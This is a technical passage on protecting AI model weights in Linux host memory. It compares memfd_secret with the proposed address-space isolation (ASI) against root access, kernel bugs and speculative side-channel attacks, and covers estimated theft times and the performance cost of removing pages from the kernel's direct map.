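Hiding pages helps least against root. It does stop root from reading them through /proc/kcore, a file that exposes memory as the kernel maps it, because the secret pages are no longer in that map. In the 2021 LWN discussion that ericonr started, Hildenbrand listed this file among the "easy" ways to read secrets that memfd_secret blocks. He also wrote that secret memory does not protect against root in most setups.

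Root can attach a debugger, load code into the kernel, or restart the serving program in an altered version that saves the weights as it loads them. Hildenbrand added some routes that an operator might overlook. With kexec, root can start a new kernel without resetting the machine, and with kdump, a second kernel saves the contents of memory after a crash. The old kernel's secret pages are ordinary RAM to a new kernel. In most virtual machines, a reboot does not clear memory either, so the data can survive it.

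Hildenbrand thought that disabling kdump and clearing secret pages before a kexec or a reboot would make it harder for root to read them, but that it might be difficult to close every route. He named the kernel's built-in debugger as a possible example. Linux's lockdown mode, which keeps root from changing the running kernel or reading its memory, blocks several of these routes but does not stop root from debugging an ordinary program. Secret memory alone cannot keep weights from an administrator, because the administrator controls the program that is allowed to read them.

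### Code running in the kernel, and the manual's three claims

Hiding a page only adds a step for an attacker who can run any code inside the kernel, because that attacker can rewrite the page tables. Many kernel exploits begin with less power, and the case for memfd_secret in the Linux man-pages rests mostly on these weaker attacks. The man-pages claim three protections but add that there is "no 100% guarantee" that the kernel can't reach the pages.

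In return-oriented programming (ROP), an attacker who can't add new code to the kernel strings together fragments of code it already contains. A fragment that copies from a direct-map address can't read secret memory, and the manual page says an attacker would need enough fragments to rebuild the missing page-table entries. But the manual page overstates the protection by saying that the kernel has no code for accessing secret memory. The kernel's user-copy functions can read secret pages while the owner's page tables are active. The kernel also contains code that makes a page's direct-map entry valid again, which it runs whenever it frees a secret page. ROP attacks need more steps against secret memory, but the manual page doesn't measure how much harder this makes them.

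Another claim is that secret memory prevents exposure between processes because a user can't accidentally pass it to the kernel for transmission. This is true only for zero-copy transfers. An ordinary send, which copies the data, still works.

The manual page's third claim is that an attacker exploiting a kernel flaw would have to create new page tables or start a privileged process that reads the secret with ptrace. This claim holds up best of the three, provided that the flaw works through the direct map. It also shows the limits of the protection, since an attacker with enough control of the kernel can do either. None of the three claims covers speculative attacks, but the strongest evidence for hiding memory from the kernel comes from the L1TF Reloaded test of such an attack, published years after the system call appeared.

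### What stays readable while the program runs

A program can't use its weights without page tables that map them. These page tables are active on every core that runs one of its threads, and they stay in use while the kernel handles the program's system calls. Removing the weights from the direct map therefore doesn't protect against flaws that make the program read its own memory. A serving program is particularly exposed to such flaws because it processes requests from strangers, and a malformed request could make it return the wrong part of its memory.

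VMScape, an attack by a virtual machine on the QEMU program that runs it, shows the same limit for speculative attacks. SecurityWeek reports that on an AMD Zen 4 processor it read 32 bytes per second and took 1,092 seconds to find and extract a secret. QEMU is an ordinary process, and its own page tables map the memory that held the secret, so removing the page from the direct map would probably not have stopped the attack.

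The guest_memfd patches have the same gap. Roy designed the option for virtual machines whose owner trusts the host's programs with all of the guest's memory and wants protection only against speculative reads through the kernel's direct map. The host program keeps its mapping of that memory, and the kernel's virtualization code reads the guest's data through this mapping, for example to emulate a device. An attack like VMScape could therefore still reach the guest's memory through the host program, though this is an inference from the design, not a published result.

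Caches and buffers inside the CPU also hold data the program has recently used. An attacker who shares a core with the program, or runs on that core just afterwards, may read this data through a flaw such as L1TF, which does not need a valid mapping. Operators still need the existing defenses, such as clearing the caches and keeping customers who don't trust each other on separate cores.

The TLB can also keep an old translation. Roy's patches at first relied on such entries disappearing by themselves, but a later version flushes them after removing a page, because on modern hardware they may not disappear soon enough. Administrators can turn this flush off.

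A program that loads weights onto a GPU may need them in host memory only briefly, because it can release the secret buffer once the GPU has its own copy. If a server keeps the weights in host memory for faster restarts, they remain exposed to attacks on the program the whole time.

### The time it takes to steal a model

Speculative attacks read memory slowly, which protects a large model much better than it protects a key. The table shows how long they would take to read a 32-byte decryption key, the 3.6 GB of Qwen-1.8B, and a 1 TB model, which is about 500 billion weights at two bytes each.

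| Reading speed | 32-byte key | 3.6 GB model | 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 byte per second (L1TF Reloaded) | 32 seconds | 114 years | 32,000 years |
| 32 bytes per second (VMScape on AMD Zen 4) | 1 second | 3.6 years | 990 years |
| 5 kB per second (assumed) | 0.006 seconds | 8 days | 6.3 years |
| 100 MB per second (assumed, for a kernel read bug) | Less than a millionth of a second | 36 seconds | 2.8 hours |

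The 5 kB per second is a round figure chosen to favor the attacker. It is of the same order of magnitude as the fastest results for Retbleed (2022) and Branch Privilege Injection (2025), two speculative attacks that let an ordinary program read kernel memory. At that speed, a thief could read the key in less than a hundredth of a second, but would need more than six years to read the 1 TB model, by which time its owner would probably have replaced it.

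The attacker must also find the data before reading it. L1TF Reloaded took 14 hours to obtain a key that took less than half an hour to read, and VMScape took 18 minutes to obtain a secret that may have been only a few dozen bytes long. The search therefore takes up nearly all of the time needed to steal a key, but adds almost nothing to the time needed to steal a large model.

Read errors also make weights harder to steal. A thief can test a key by trying to decrypt something with it, and L1TF Reloaded checked its key by testing whether the numbers it had read were prime. There is no similar test for a single weight, so where half the bytes come out wrong, as on Google Cloud, the thief would have to read each part of the model several times.

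If the operator stores the weights encrypted, the key is the first thing to hide. A thief with the key and a copy of the encrypted file has the whole model, and copying the file from a disk or a network is much faster than reading memory through a side channel. Credentials for the storage service that holds the weights may be just as valuable. The key and credentials are short enough to fit in one or two secret pages, and the CPU usually does the decryption, so no GPU has to read them.

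Hiding the decryption key with memfd_secret works only if the serving program itself does the decryption. Linux's disk encryption keeps the key in the kernel's own memory, where memfd_secret can't hide it. Secret memory must also hold the values that the program's encryption library derives from the key, because a thief can use them in place of the key.

The argument for protecting keys before weights depends on the attack being slow. A kernel bug that reads memory directly can be many thousands of times faster than a speculative attack. At an assumed 100 MB per second, an attacker could read a whole 1 TB model from the direct map in under three hours, even if the key were hidden. An operator who worries mainly about such bugs therefore has reason to hide both the key and the weights.

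Small models are also at risk from slower attacks. At 5 kB per second, reading Qwen-1.8B would take about eight days, which is feasible for an attacker who can keep a virtual machine on the same host for that long. An attacker also doesn't always need to read the whole model. If a company adapts a public model by training 100 MB of extra weights and keeps those weights private, an attacker could download the public part and read the private part in less than six hours.

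A popular model may also run on many servers. An attacker with access to 1,000 of them could read a different thousandth of the weights from each, cutting the six years to just over two days, plus the time needed to find the weights on each machine. Getting a virtual machine onto that many of the right hosts would be difficult and expensive, but the six-year estimate for a single server does not rule out this attack.

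## What does address-space isolation hide, and has Linux adopted it?

Address-space isolation (ASI) is a proposed change to the Linux kernel that would hide every program's memory from most kernel code, without changes to the programs. The kernel does most of its work using a second set of page tables that omits sensitive pages. When it needs a sensitive page, it switches to the full tables and clears the parts of the CPU that an attacker could exploit. Google runs a version of ASI in its cloud, but mainline Linux, the kernel that Torvalds releases, does not include it.

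### A cheaper form of an expensive defense

Brendan Jackman, a kernel developer at Google, has posted the public versions of ASI since 2024. His draft documentation for *mm: ASI direct map management* (2025) starts from a defense that would stop most well-known transient-execution attacks but slow systems down too much for most users. The kernel would remove all secrets from the page tables that untrusted code runs on and turn off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two threads share one core and therefore its caches. Whenever a program or virtual machine entered the kernel, the kernel would clear the branch predictor, because an attacker may have trained it to steer the kernel's speculation. Before returning, it would clear the L1 data cache and the core's internal buffers, which may hold traces of other programs' data.

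ASI does all of this too, but only when the kernel is about to use memory that might hold a secret. Most entries to the kernel don't need that memory, so flushes become rare. The kernel can then use thorough, general flushes without too much overhead, instead of a custom fix for each new flaw. In 2022, Ofir Weisse, who worked on Google's early version, claimed that ASI would cut the work of handling a new vulnerability to between three and ten lines of code (Corbet, 2022, *A call to reconsider address-space isolation*).

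When the kernel needs a sensitive page, its access triggers an ordinary page fault. Weisse pointed out that speculative execution never causes a page fault. A fault therefore means that the kernel is actually accessing the page. The fault handler switches page tables and the interrupted instruction runs again, so most kernel code doesn't need to change.

### Two system calls

In the listing below, a program calls getpid to get its own process number, then calls read to load part of a weights file that is already in the page cache.

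```
getpid:
    the kernel starts on the restricted tables
    it finds the number in its own record of the process
    it returns to the program

read:
    the kernel starts on the restricted tables
    it finds which physical page holds the data
    it tries to copy the data from the page's direct-map address
    the restricted tables lack that address: page fault
        clear the branch predictor
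        pause the other thread on this core
        switch to the full tables
    the copy runs again and succeeds
    the kernel finishes the call on the full tables
    before returning to the program:
        switch back to the restricted tables
        clear the caches and buffers
        let the other thread resume
```

The getpid case is inferred from the rule for which pages are sensitive, not taken from a published trace. Jackman's performance tests confirm the read case, because reading cached files was the slowest operation in early versions.

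During the second half of the read call, the full tables are active, so every program's memory has a kernel address again, including another program's weights. An attacker can cause this at any time by reading a file. The kernel protects the weights by flushing the attacker's training from the branch predictor before it starts using the full tables, and flushing traces of other programs' data before the attacker's code runs again. ASI therefore depends on complete flushes in a way that memfd_secret does not, because a secret page has no direct-map address in any kernel tables.

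ASI works the same way for virtual machines. When a virtual machine needs the host kernel to do something, such as emulate a device, the CPU exits the virtual machine and enters the host kernel, which starts on the restricted page tables. Weisse said the kernel can handle many of these exits without mapping sensitive memory.

The public prototypes do not yet implement everything in the listing. In December 2025, Jackman still listed pausing the other thread as later work. Without that step, an attacker on the other thread could watch the shared caches while the kernel used the full tables. According to the draft documentation, ASI is incomplete and offers no security guarantees.

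Linux already has a narrower defense of this kind, kernel page-table isolation, which protects against Meltdown. It gives each process a reduced set of page tables for user mode and a full set for kernel mode, and the kernel switches between them on every entry and return. Corbet calls this an example of ASI. Its protection ends when a program makes a system call, whereas Jackman's proposal runs most kernel code on reduced tables as well. His January 2025 version turned kernel page-table isolation off when ASI was on, presumably because Meltdown could then reach only memory that the patches treat as not sensitive.

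### Which flush each switch needs

*Let's merge ASI* (Jackman, 2025), presented at the Linux Plumbers Conference, describes how the kernel would choose its flushes. It divides the software on a machine into domains: the kernel, each virtual machine, the host program that runs it (such as QEMU), and other processes. The flush needed for a switch between domains depends on which domain trusts which.

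| Switch | What could go wrong | What the kernel clears |
|---|---|---|
| From a process to the kernel's full tables | The process has trained the branch predictor to steer the kernel | Branch predictor |
| From the full tables back to a process | The process reads traces of other programs' data | Caches and buffers |
| From one process to another | Either process attacks the other | Both |
| From a host program to its virtual machine | The virtual machine reads traces of the host program's data | Caches and buffers |
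| From a virtual machine to its host program | The virtual machine has trained the branch predictor to steer the host program | Branch predictor |

VMScape, in which a virtual machine read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second, belongs in the bottom row. A kernel that applied Jackman's rule would clear the predictor before QEMU ran again. According to his timeline, he had shared a version with this protection before the attack became public.

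The claim rests on the design, as the slides include no test of the exploit against ASI. Linux had fixed VMScape with a flush of its own. Two months before the slides, Dave Hansen, an Intel engineer who helps maintain the x86 code, had suggested checking how much simpler and faster the fix would have been with ASI. Jackman promised to look into it, but his December slides contain no figures.

If ASI works as designed, it protects the weights against VMScape, which memfd_secret does not. Both mechanisms leave the weights in the serving program's page tables, but ASI clears the branch predictor that the attacker would use to reach them.

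### ASI and memfd_secret compared

| | memfd_secret | ASI |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the application | It must allocate its buffers with a special call | None |
| Memory covered | The pages a program chooses | All programs' memory and the page cache, by default |
| Pinning a buffer for a GPU | Fails | Works |
| Speculative reads through the direct map | Find no mapping | Find no mapping on the restricted tables; flushes protect the full tables |
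| Reads through a kernel bug | Fail if they go through the direct map | Succeed |
| Root reading memory through debugging interfaces | Fails | Works |
| An attacker running code in the kernel | Has to restore the mapping first | Can switch to the full tables |

Several ASI entries in this table are inferences from the design. Page pinning works because the kernel still treats the pages as normal memory and hands them to a driver as usual. DMA works because devices don't use the CPU's page tables. If the driver reads the buffer through the direct map, the read causes a page fault, and the kernel switches to its full address space and continues.

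Because of the same automatic switch, ASI doesn't protect against ordinary kernel read bugs. If an attacker exploits a bug to make the kernel read a page of someone else's weights, the CPU raises a page fault, as it would for a secret page. But the ASI fault handler can't distinguish this read from a legitimate one, so it maps the page and the read succeeds without an error in the log. When asked about removing virtual machines' memory from the direct map altogether, Jackman wrote that he supposed that approach prevented some software exploits, whereas ASI "only helps with HW vulns".

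ASI therefore does not protect against attacks that could copy a large model within hours. An operator could keep a decryption key in secret memory and use ASI for everything else. The key would then have no kernel address in either set of page tables.

### Which pages count as sensitive

The kernel decides whether a page is sensitive when it allocates the page. Kernel code requests memory with a set of flags, and one combination, GFP_USER, marks memory that user programs will access. *Address Space Isolation (ASI) 2024* (Jackman, 2024) added a flag called __GFP_SENSITIVE and made it part of GFP_USER. Pages without the flag stay mapped in the restricted tables. In January 2025, Jackman described this as a "denylist" mode, in which those tables contain the direct map except for pages allocated with GFP_USER.

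According to Corbet, fully carrying out the more ambitious 2022 proposal would have meant checking every place where the kernel allocates memory or declares a variable and deciding whether its contents were sensitive. Jackman considered the opposite default, an allowlist, which treats all memory as sensitive unless a developer marks it as safe. He agreed that this would be more secure, but it would make performance hard to predict, because an unrelated kernel change could make a common operation touch an unmarked page and suddenly slow the machine down. He preferred to start with the denylist, which operators could run in production sooner, and extend it over time.

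Jackman also explained why the kernel can't determine a page's status from the running code. He expected that some parts of the kernel would need to allocate both sensitive and nonsensitive memory, so each request has to specify which kind to allocate.

The denylist covers the largest copies of a model's weights, though not every copy.

| Memory | Missing from the restricted tables? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
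| The serving program's own buffers | Yes | The GFP_USER rule |
| The weights file in the page cache | Yes | Jackman's description and tests |
| A buffer that the program allocates and then pins for the GPU | Yes | Inference: pinning doesn't change how the kernel allocated the page |
| A buffer that the GPU driver allocates | Open | Depends on the driver's flags |
| The kernel's network buffers | Probably not | Inference: the kernel allocates them for its own use |
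| A disk-encryption key held by the kernel | Probably not | Inference: the kernel allocates it for its own use |

The driver's own buffers matter because many programs ask the GPU driver for pinned memory instead of pinning a buffer they already have. If the driver requests this memory with GFP_USER, the restricted tables leave it out. If it uses GFP_KERNEL, the usual choice for the kernel's own data, the staging buffer stays mapped, and the weights in it are as exposed to speculative reads as they are today. Comments in the kernel source recommend GFP_USER for buffers that a program maps and a device reads by DMA, and give graphics as an example, but nothing forces a driver to follow them. Jackman doesn't mention GPU drivers in his descriptions of the patches, so it remains unclear whether these buffers would be hidden.

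A driver that used GFP_USER might still expose its buffers through vmalloc or vmap, which drivers use to give scattered pages one continuous range of kernel addresses. The 2024 patches mapped all memory that the kernel reaches through these functions into the restricted tables, so a staging buffer mapped this way could have an address there even though its direct-map address was missing. This is an inference from the list of patches, and a later version may treat such memory differently.

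An operator who wanted to rely on ASI could avoid both problems by having the serving program allocate ordinary memory and ask the driver to pin it. The network buffers and the disk-encryption key would still need other protection.

Jackman acknowledged that ASI "deliberately drops protection for at least some memory", so it can never exactly replace the existing defenses. He called making ASI the default a moderately bold policy decision.

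### From a 70% slowdown to 13%

Weisse reported in 2022 that ASI's overhead was 2 to 14%, depending on the benchmark. That version protected a host only against its virtual machines. When Jackman extended ASI to ordinary processes in January 2025, throughput fell by 70% in a test that read files in 4 KiB pieces. The restricted page tables didn't include the page cache, so each read required a switch to the full tables and the associated flushes, even though the program was allowed to read the data.

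In August 2025, Jackman reported a fix in *First steps for ASI*. Before copying from the page cache, the kernel briefly maps the page into a region of kernel addresses that belongs only to the calling process, so the copy needs no page fault or address-space switch. Only the current core uses the mapping, so the kernel can remove it afterwards without interrupting other cores. Jackman first called this the ephmap, for "ephemeral mapping", and later the mermap.

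Another core that runs the same process could still pick up a stale translation speculatively. Jackman replied that this is harmless while the process is allowed to read the page. The kernel needs to flush those translations only when the process loses that right, for example when it closes the file or the page leaves the cache. Such events are rare, and many already involve large TLB flushes.

He measured the new version on an Intel Sapphire Rapids server, with the branch predictor fully flushed on every switch to the full tables. The file test used the benchmarking tool FIO to read at random from tmpfs, an in-memory file system.

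| Test | ASI off | ASI on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reads from tmpfs | 1,003,102 per second | 871,928 per second | 13.1% fewer |
| Building a kernel on the host | 34.84 seconds | 37.50 seconds | 7.6% longer |
| Building a kernel in a virtual machine | 52.73 seconds | 55.80 seconds | 5.8% longer |
| Building a kernel on the host, without the predictor flush | 35.10 seconds | 36.85 seconds | 5.0% longer |

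The file test improved more than the percentages suggest. A 70% drop in throughput means each read takes 3.3 times as long, while a 13.1% drop means it takes 15% longer, so the extra time per read fell by a factor of about 15. Jackman still called the results "kinda disappointing".

The tests are pessimistic because they include a predictor flush that no known flaw in this processor requires. Jackman added it to imitate the defenses that future discoveries might make necessary, because without it, tests on this processor would have understated how much ASI slows the system. The 13% is optimistic, however, since he built the fix directly into the code for tmpfs and the figure does not apply to files on a disk. A file system such as ext4 also has its own records that the kernel would have to include in the restricted tables.

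He traced most of the remaining slowdown to unnecessary switches. The prototype switched to the full tables whenever the kernel changed threads, zeroed a new page, or copied a program's page because of a write. Copying a page requires two temporary mappings at once, and the prototype could make only one. Hildenbrand noticed that only the thread switches should affect the file test, and Jackman admitted he had no specific theory for why that test was still slow.

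Neither benchmark closely resembles loading model weights. A loader that reads 1 MiB per call copies 256 pages of 4 KiB, and even without the ephmap one switch would cover all of them, so the overhead per byte should be much lower than in the file test. ASI should add little overhead to direct I/O reads, because the kernel doesn't touch the contents. Setting up the buffer is a bigger concern, because the kernel has to zero each new page. In the prototype, each of the roughly 880,000 4 KiB pages in a Qwen-1.8B buffer could cause a switch, while 2 MiB pages would reduce the total to about 1,700. These estimates are based on the design, and nobody has published a measurement of ASI on a model server.

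### Google's deployment

Google has used ASI as a defense between virtual machines and their hosts since at least 2024. In July 2024, Jackman wrote that the internal version reduced performance by less than 5% on all of Google's end-to-end measures, and often by less than 1%. Google later extended ASI to the machines affected by L1TF Reloaded. Its security engineers have written working exploits to check that ASI stops them. Jackman says this testing gave the team confidence, but he doesn't list results.

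In October 2025 he said that Google had kept the slowdown below 1% in the vast majority of cases. If a workload slows by 5%, his team doesn't bother asking for permission to turn ASI on. He thought ASI could eventually be faster than today's defenses, because Google still runs many of them alongside it and could switch some off once it was sure that ASI covered the same attacks.

These figures support ASI for virtual machines but provide little evidence about ordinary processes. As of August 2025, Google had not used ASI to isolate processes running directly on a host. Google's internal code is also very different from the patches Jackman has proposed for Linux. He expects the way the internal code manages the direct map to run into a performance problem that Google can't fix.

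If a model runs in a virtual machine on Google Cloud, ASI on the host helps protect its weights against other customers' virtual machines. ASI on the host does nothing inside the model's own virtual machine, where the customer's kernel still has an ordinary direct map.

### What the maintainers objected to

Junaid Shahid of Google posted the first public version of the company's design in February 2022, building on earlier work by Alexandre Chartre. At that year's Plumbers conference, Shahid said that nobody had really opposed the idea but few had shown interest in merging it. Hansen did object that the patches added a lot of code for a narrow use, since they did nothing for system calls, and that deciding which memory was sensitive would burden developers throughout the kernel. Corbet expected the work to stay outside the mainline kernel indefinitely.

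The denylist partly answers the concern about the burden on developers, because a single change to GFP_USER covers most private data. The complaint about narrow use came up again in 2024. In the abstract of his talk *Address Space Isolation is ready* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025), Jackman reported hearing that the x86 developers weren't interested in a version that worked only for virtual machines, because they would still have to write a separate fix for every flaw that a local program could exploit. In response, the January 2025 version extended ASI to ordinary processes. Its 70% slowdown then became the main obstacle, and the August prototype was meant to show that the slowdown could be overcome.

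Lorenzo Stoakes, a memory-management developer, found the approach sensible but said the numbers had to come down significantly. He suggested merging a minimal version that was off by default, with its limits and drawbacks documented, and improving it later. Jackman thought even a minimal version would be too much for reviewers to read at once.

Jackman posted a first installment of 21 patches in September 2025, which built the restricted version of the direct map but did not yet use it. Konrad Rzeszutek Wilk of Oracle asked whether Roy's guest_memfd patches, which remove virtual machines' memory from the direct map, would achieve much the same with fewer changes. Jackman replied that he supported that work but it solved a different problem. It covers only virtual machines and requires changes to the program that runs them, whereas most Linux users also need protection between ordinary processes.

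Hansen objected that Linux doesn't merge code that has no practical use for anyone by itself. As a model, he pointed to the work on protection keys, a CPU feature that lets a program restrict access to groups of its own pages. The developers had split that work so that the internal changes gave users a small security benefit as soon as they were merged. He also said that at least one of the page allocator's maintainers had to clearly agree to the new allocation flag, or the approach was ["dead in the water"]. Jackman accepted the point about useful code and said he would try to go from no ASI to a useful ASI in a single patch series.

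Jackman feared that the memory-management reviewers saw no point in careful review until the x86 developers had accepted ASI in principle, while the x86 developers were waiting for the memory-management side to settle the details. Hansen joked that Jackman was about halfway done and had two or three rewrites left.

### What Linux has merged

By December 2025, Jackman had changed his plan so that each step would be useful on its own. He would first help the guest_memfd developers, who needed a faster way to take pages out of the direct map, and then reuse the result for ASI. His slides list twelve steps, starting with the temporary mapping and then two changes to the page allocator. Step four is to add the restricted tables, step six is to protect both virtual machines and processes, step nine is to turn ASI on by default, and the last is to support Arm processors.

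The work was still in its opening steps in July 2026, when Jackman (2026) posted the third version of the page-allocator series, *mm: Add ALLOC_UNMAPPED and AS_NO_DIRECT_MAP*. He calls the series a "Trojan horse" for ASI. It contains the temporary mapping and a way to allocate pages that are already unmapped, but no restricted tables. Because few flag bits remain, this version replaces the new allocation flag with an internal one that only memory-management code can set.

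ASI is almost certainly absent from Linux 7.3 and 7.4. Torvalds released 7.3 on 18 October 2026 and opened testing of 7.4 two weeks later, according to TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026). TecAdmin doesn't list ASI among the headline changes in 7.4, and Phoronix's *Linux 7.3 Released With Faster I/O Performance, AMD Zen 6 Preparations* doesn't mention it. Such lists can miss small changes, but a new set of kernel page tables would be a major one. Kernel page-table isolation remains the only form of the idea that mainline Linux uses.

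Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, plans to make 7.3 this year's long-term support version, which many servers will run for years. Those servers will not have ASI unless a Linux distributor adds it separately or their operators build a kernel from Jackman's development branches, which he describes as prototypes.

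## What does unmapping cost for buffers of many gigabytes?

When the kernel removes a page from the direct map, it may have to split a huge mapping into small ones, which slows its later memory accesses, and it has to flush the page's old translation from every core's TLB. This overhead doesn't matter for a password manager that hides one key, but model weights can fill tens of millions of pages, and memfd_secret removes them one at a time.

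For a buffer of that size, the flushes are probably a bigger problem than the small mappings. In Rapoport's tests, small mappings caused a slowdown of less than 10%, even when the whole direct map consisted of them. The flushes could take longer than loading the weights, but this is an estimate because nobody appears to have published a time per page for memfd_secret.

### How one hidden page splits a huge mapping

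A huge mapping is a single page-table entry with one set of permissions, so the kernel can't mark just 4 KiB of it invalid. To unmap a 4 KiB page covered by a 1 GiB entry, the kernel replaces that entry with 512 entries for 2 MiB each. It then replaces the 2 MiB entry that covers the page with 512 entries for 4 KiB each, and marks the page's entry invalid. Mapping the rest of the gigabyte now takes 1,022 translations instead of one.

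A few splits do little harm, but they add up as a machine runs. *Reducing direct-map fragmentation with __GFP_UNMAPPED* (2023), an LWN article, gives the example of systems that often load BPF programs, which are small programs that run inside the kernel. Each load can split another huge mapping because the kernel must change the permissions of the pages that hold the new code.

A secret buffer splits more of the direct map when its pages are scattered. The 262,144 pages of a 1 GiB buffer fit into 512 blocks of 2 MiB if they are next to each other. If every page fell into a different block, the buffer would split 512 GiB of the direct map. Real buffers fall in between, because the kernel tries to hand out neighboring pages together.

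The mappings also stay split after the program releases its memory. In June 2026, Yang proposed in *restore large page mappings in direct map for secretmem* that the kernel try to rebuild the huge mapping whenever it returns a secret page to the direct map.

### Measurements of the slowdown

In January 2021, while developers were still debating memfd_secret, Intel tested how the size of the mappings in the direct map affects performance. Xing (2021), in *Test report for kernel direct mapping performance*, compared three kernels on four server platforms with 128 to 512 GB of RAM. One kernel could use mappings of up to 1 GiB, another only up to 2 MiB, and the last only 4 KiB. The 11 benchmarks had 259 test cases covering memory, CPU scheduling, networking, disk access and databases.

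The 1 GiB kernel had the best result in more cases than either the 2 MiB or the 4 KiB kernel, but in most cases one of those two did better. Xing concluded that 1 GiB mappings were a good default, and that people who gained something from smaller ones, such as better security, had no reason to avoid them. Hocko had expected much larger differences and asked whether such narrow benchmarks put enough pressure on the TLB to show the effect. Xing conceded that some might not, but thought that the vm-scalability and will-it-scale suites did.

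*Leading items* (2023), a weekly edition of LWN, reports that Rapoport reached a stronger conclusion two years later, opening a talk in May 2023 by saying he no longer thought the kernel needed to worry about splits. He had spent years trying to avoid them, and as late as that March he cited Intel's report as evidence that most benchmarks ran faster with large pages. (That is compatible with Xing's summary, since 2 MiB pages are also large.) The talk presented results from tests of his own patches, which kept hidden pages together so that fewer mappings would split.

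The improvements from his patches were far smaller than the measurement noise. He published results for AMD processors and said that Intel ones behaved similarly. In the worst case, a direct map made entirely of 4 KiB pages, he found a "single-digit" percentage loss. His explanation was that programs' own translations fill most of the TLB, so the kernel has to look up its translations again on each kernel entry, whatever their size. He said huge mappings still seemed to help for the kernel's own code.

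The worst-case test is the most useful for an operator with a lot of weights, because its kernel had already split the direct map as much as any secret buffer could. A few percent is therefore a reasonable upper limit for workloads like those Rapoport ran. Vlastimil Babka, another memory-management developer, worried about the memory used by the extra page tables. Rapoport thought this too small to matter, and on a server with 2 TiB of RAM the page tables for a fully split map take only about 4 GiB.

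The talk led Linux to enable memfd_secret by default. When a colleague of Roy's cited its results in November 2024, Hansen (2024), in *Direct Map Removal for guest_memfd*, called them interesting but thought developers were "pretty far away from saying that the kernel doesn't need large mappings". Kevin Brodsky of Arm proposed a session on the subject for the Linux Plumbers Conference of October 2026. In the proposal, *Direct map fragmentation*, Brodsky (2026) writes that recent measurements on x86 and Arm processors suggest "a more nuanced picture" than Rapoport's and that power consumption also deserves attention, but gives no figures.

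The performance loss from splitting the direct map also matters more now than in 2021, because more features split it. Brodsky's list includes secret memory, the memory of confidential virtual machines, and page tables that the kernel guards with protection keys. An average loss of a few percent is small for one server but would be significant if it affected every Linux machine.

### One flush for every page

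On x86, a core that removes a direct-map entry usually has to interrupt the other cores and wait for them to flush their cached copies of it. Any core may have used the direct map, so the kernel can't limit the interruption to the cores that run the program. Newer AMD processors can do the flush in hardware without interrupts, according to Jackman's comment on Corbet's article. Returning a page to the direct map needs no flush, so flushing slows a program when it fills its buffer but not when it releases it.

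A 100 GiB buffer has 26,214,400 pages of 4 KiB, and memfd_secret currently needs a separate fault and flush for each one. On a server with 128 cores and no hardware support, the flushes would interrupt other cores up to 3.3 billion times, slowing any other programs running on them. The table shows how long the program itself would wait, given two assumed delays per page.

| Buffer | Pages to fault in and flush | At an assumed 1 microsecond each | At an assumed 5 microseconds each |
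|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GiB, reused | 262,144 | 0.3 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Qwen-1.8B, 3.6 GB | About 880,000 | 0.9 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| 100 GiB | 26,214,400 | 26 seconds | 2.2 minutes |
| 1 TB model | About 244 million | 4.1 minutes | 20 minutes |

Kabakibo and colleagues needed nearly five seconds to load a 16-billion-parameter model from the page cache. If each weight took two bytes, that is about 6.4 GB per second, and loading 100 GiB would take about 17 seconds. Preparing a 100 GiB secret buffer would take longer than that, even at one microsecond per page.

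The program could spread its faults over several threads, but every flush would still interrupt the other cores. It could also allocate the buffer once and keep it until the program exits, which moves the delay to startup.

A program can reduce the overhead of unmapping by reusing a small buffer. With 1 GiB of secret memory, it faults once on each of 262,144 pages, then moves 100 GiB of weights through the buffer in 100 rounds without any more faults or flushes. The overhead falls by a factor of 100 and no longer grows with the model. This only suits a program that sends each part of the weights somewhere else before it loads the next. A GPU loader does this, but the GPU's driver can't currently pin secret memory.

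Small pages also add overhead beyond flushes and split mappings. The program's own page tables map secret memory in 4 KiB pages, while ordinary memory can use 2 MiB pages. To decrypt or copy 100 GiB of weights, the CPU needs 26 million translations for a secret buffer, compared with 51,200 for an ordinary buffer in huge pages. The published tests changed only the kernel's mappings, so they don't measure this overhead.

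### Pools of pages that are already unmapped

The obvious remedy is to unmap memory in large blocks and hand out pages from those blocks as programs ask for them. One flush then covers many pages, and the splits are limited to a few places.

Rapoport proposed this for memfd_secret in September 2020, with a pool of 2 MiB pages for each secret file. Zijlstra (2020), another kernel developer, pointed out that a program could get around it by opening many files, each with its own pool. Rapoport removed this design in February 2021 at Hocko's request.

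In March 2023, Rapoport tried again with a cache for the whole kernel, described in *Prototype for direct map awareness in page allocator*. The cache starts empty. When it runs short, it takes a 2 MiB block from the kernel's page allocator, or the largest piece available, and removes it from the direct map. When the system runs low on memory, the cache gives pages back. Rapoport connected memfd_secret to the cache and also tried using the cache for the memory that holds loadable kernel modules.

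Rick Edgecombe objected that a separate allocator would lack the main allocator's features. For example, the cache did not track which processor each page was closest to, which affects speed on servers with several processors. Rapoport agreed that no separate cache could support everything the main allocator does. Sean Christopherson, who maintains KVM, the kernel's virtualization code, was interested in using the cache for virtual machines' memory. Two months later Rapoport concluded from his benchmarks that the kernel didn't need the cache, at least to prevent splits.

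Jackman revived the idea because address-space isolation (ASI) must keep far more memory out of its restricted page tables than memfd_secret hides. In the long run, he wants most of a system's memory to come from an allocator that can hide it, so he considered a separate cache unsuitable and changed the main page allocator instead. He posted the first version of his patches in February 2026. The second, in March, used the new allocator for memfd_secret, and the third followed on 26 July.

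The allocator already sorts free memory into blocks, usually 2 MiB on x86, according to whether it can move the pages in them. Jackman adds a label that records whether a block is in the direct map. Jackman (2026), in *mm/page_alloc*, contains the code that moves blocks between the two groups, which works like this:

```
the kernel needs an unmapped page:
    look for a free page in a block that is already unmapped
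    if there is none:
        take a whole free block that is still in the direct map
        mark the block's direct-map entries invalid
        flush the block's old translations from the TLB, once
        label the block as unmapped
        keep the rest of its pages for later requests
    hand over one page

the kernel needs an ordinary page, and no mapped page is free:
    take a whole free block that is unmapped
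    make its direct-map entries valid again
    fill the whole block with zeroes
    label the block as mapped
    hand over one page
```

With this code, a 100 GiB secret buffer would need about 51,200 direct-map flushes instead of 26 million, and a 1 GiB buffer would need 512. These figures are calculated from the block size and assume that no unmapped blocks exist yet. When a program releases its secret memory, the pages stay in unmapped blocks, so the next program to ask for them needs no flush. Splits also do less harm, because unmapping a whole 2 MiB block may break up a 1 GiB mapping but leaves the neighboring 2 MiB mappings whole.

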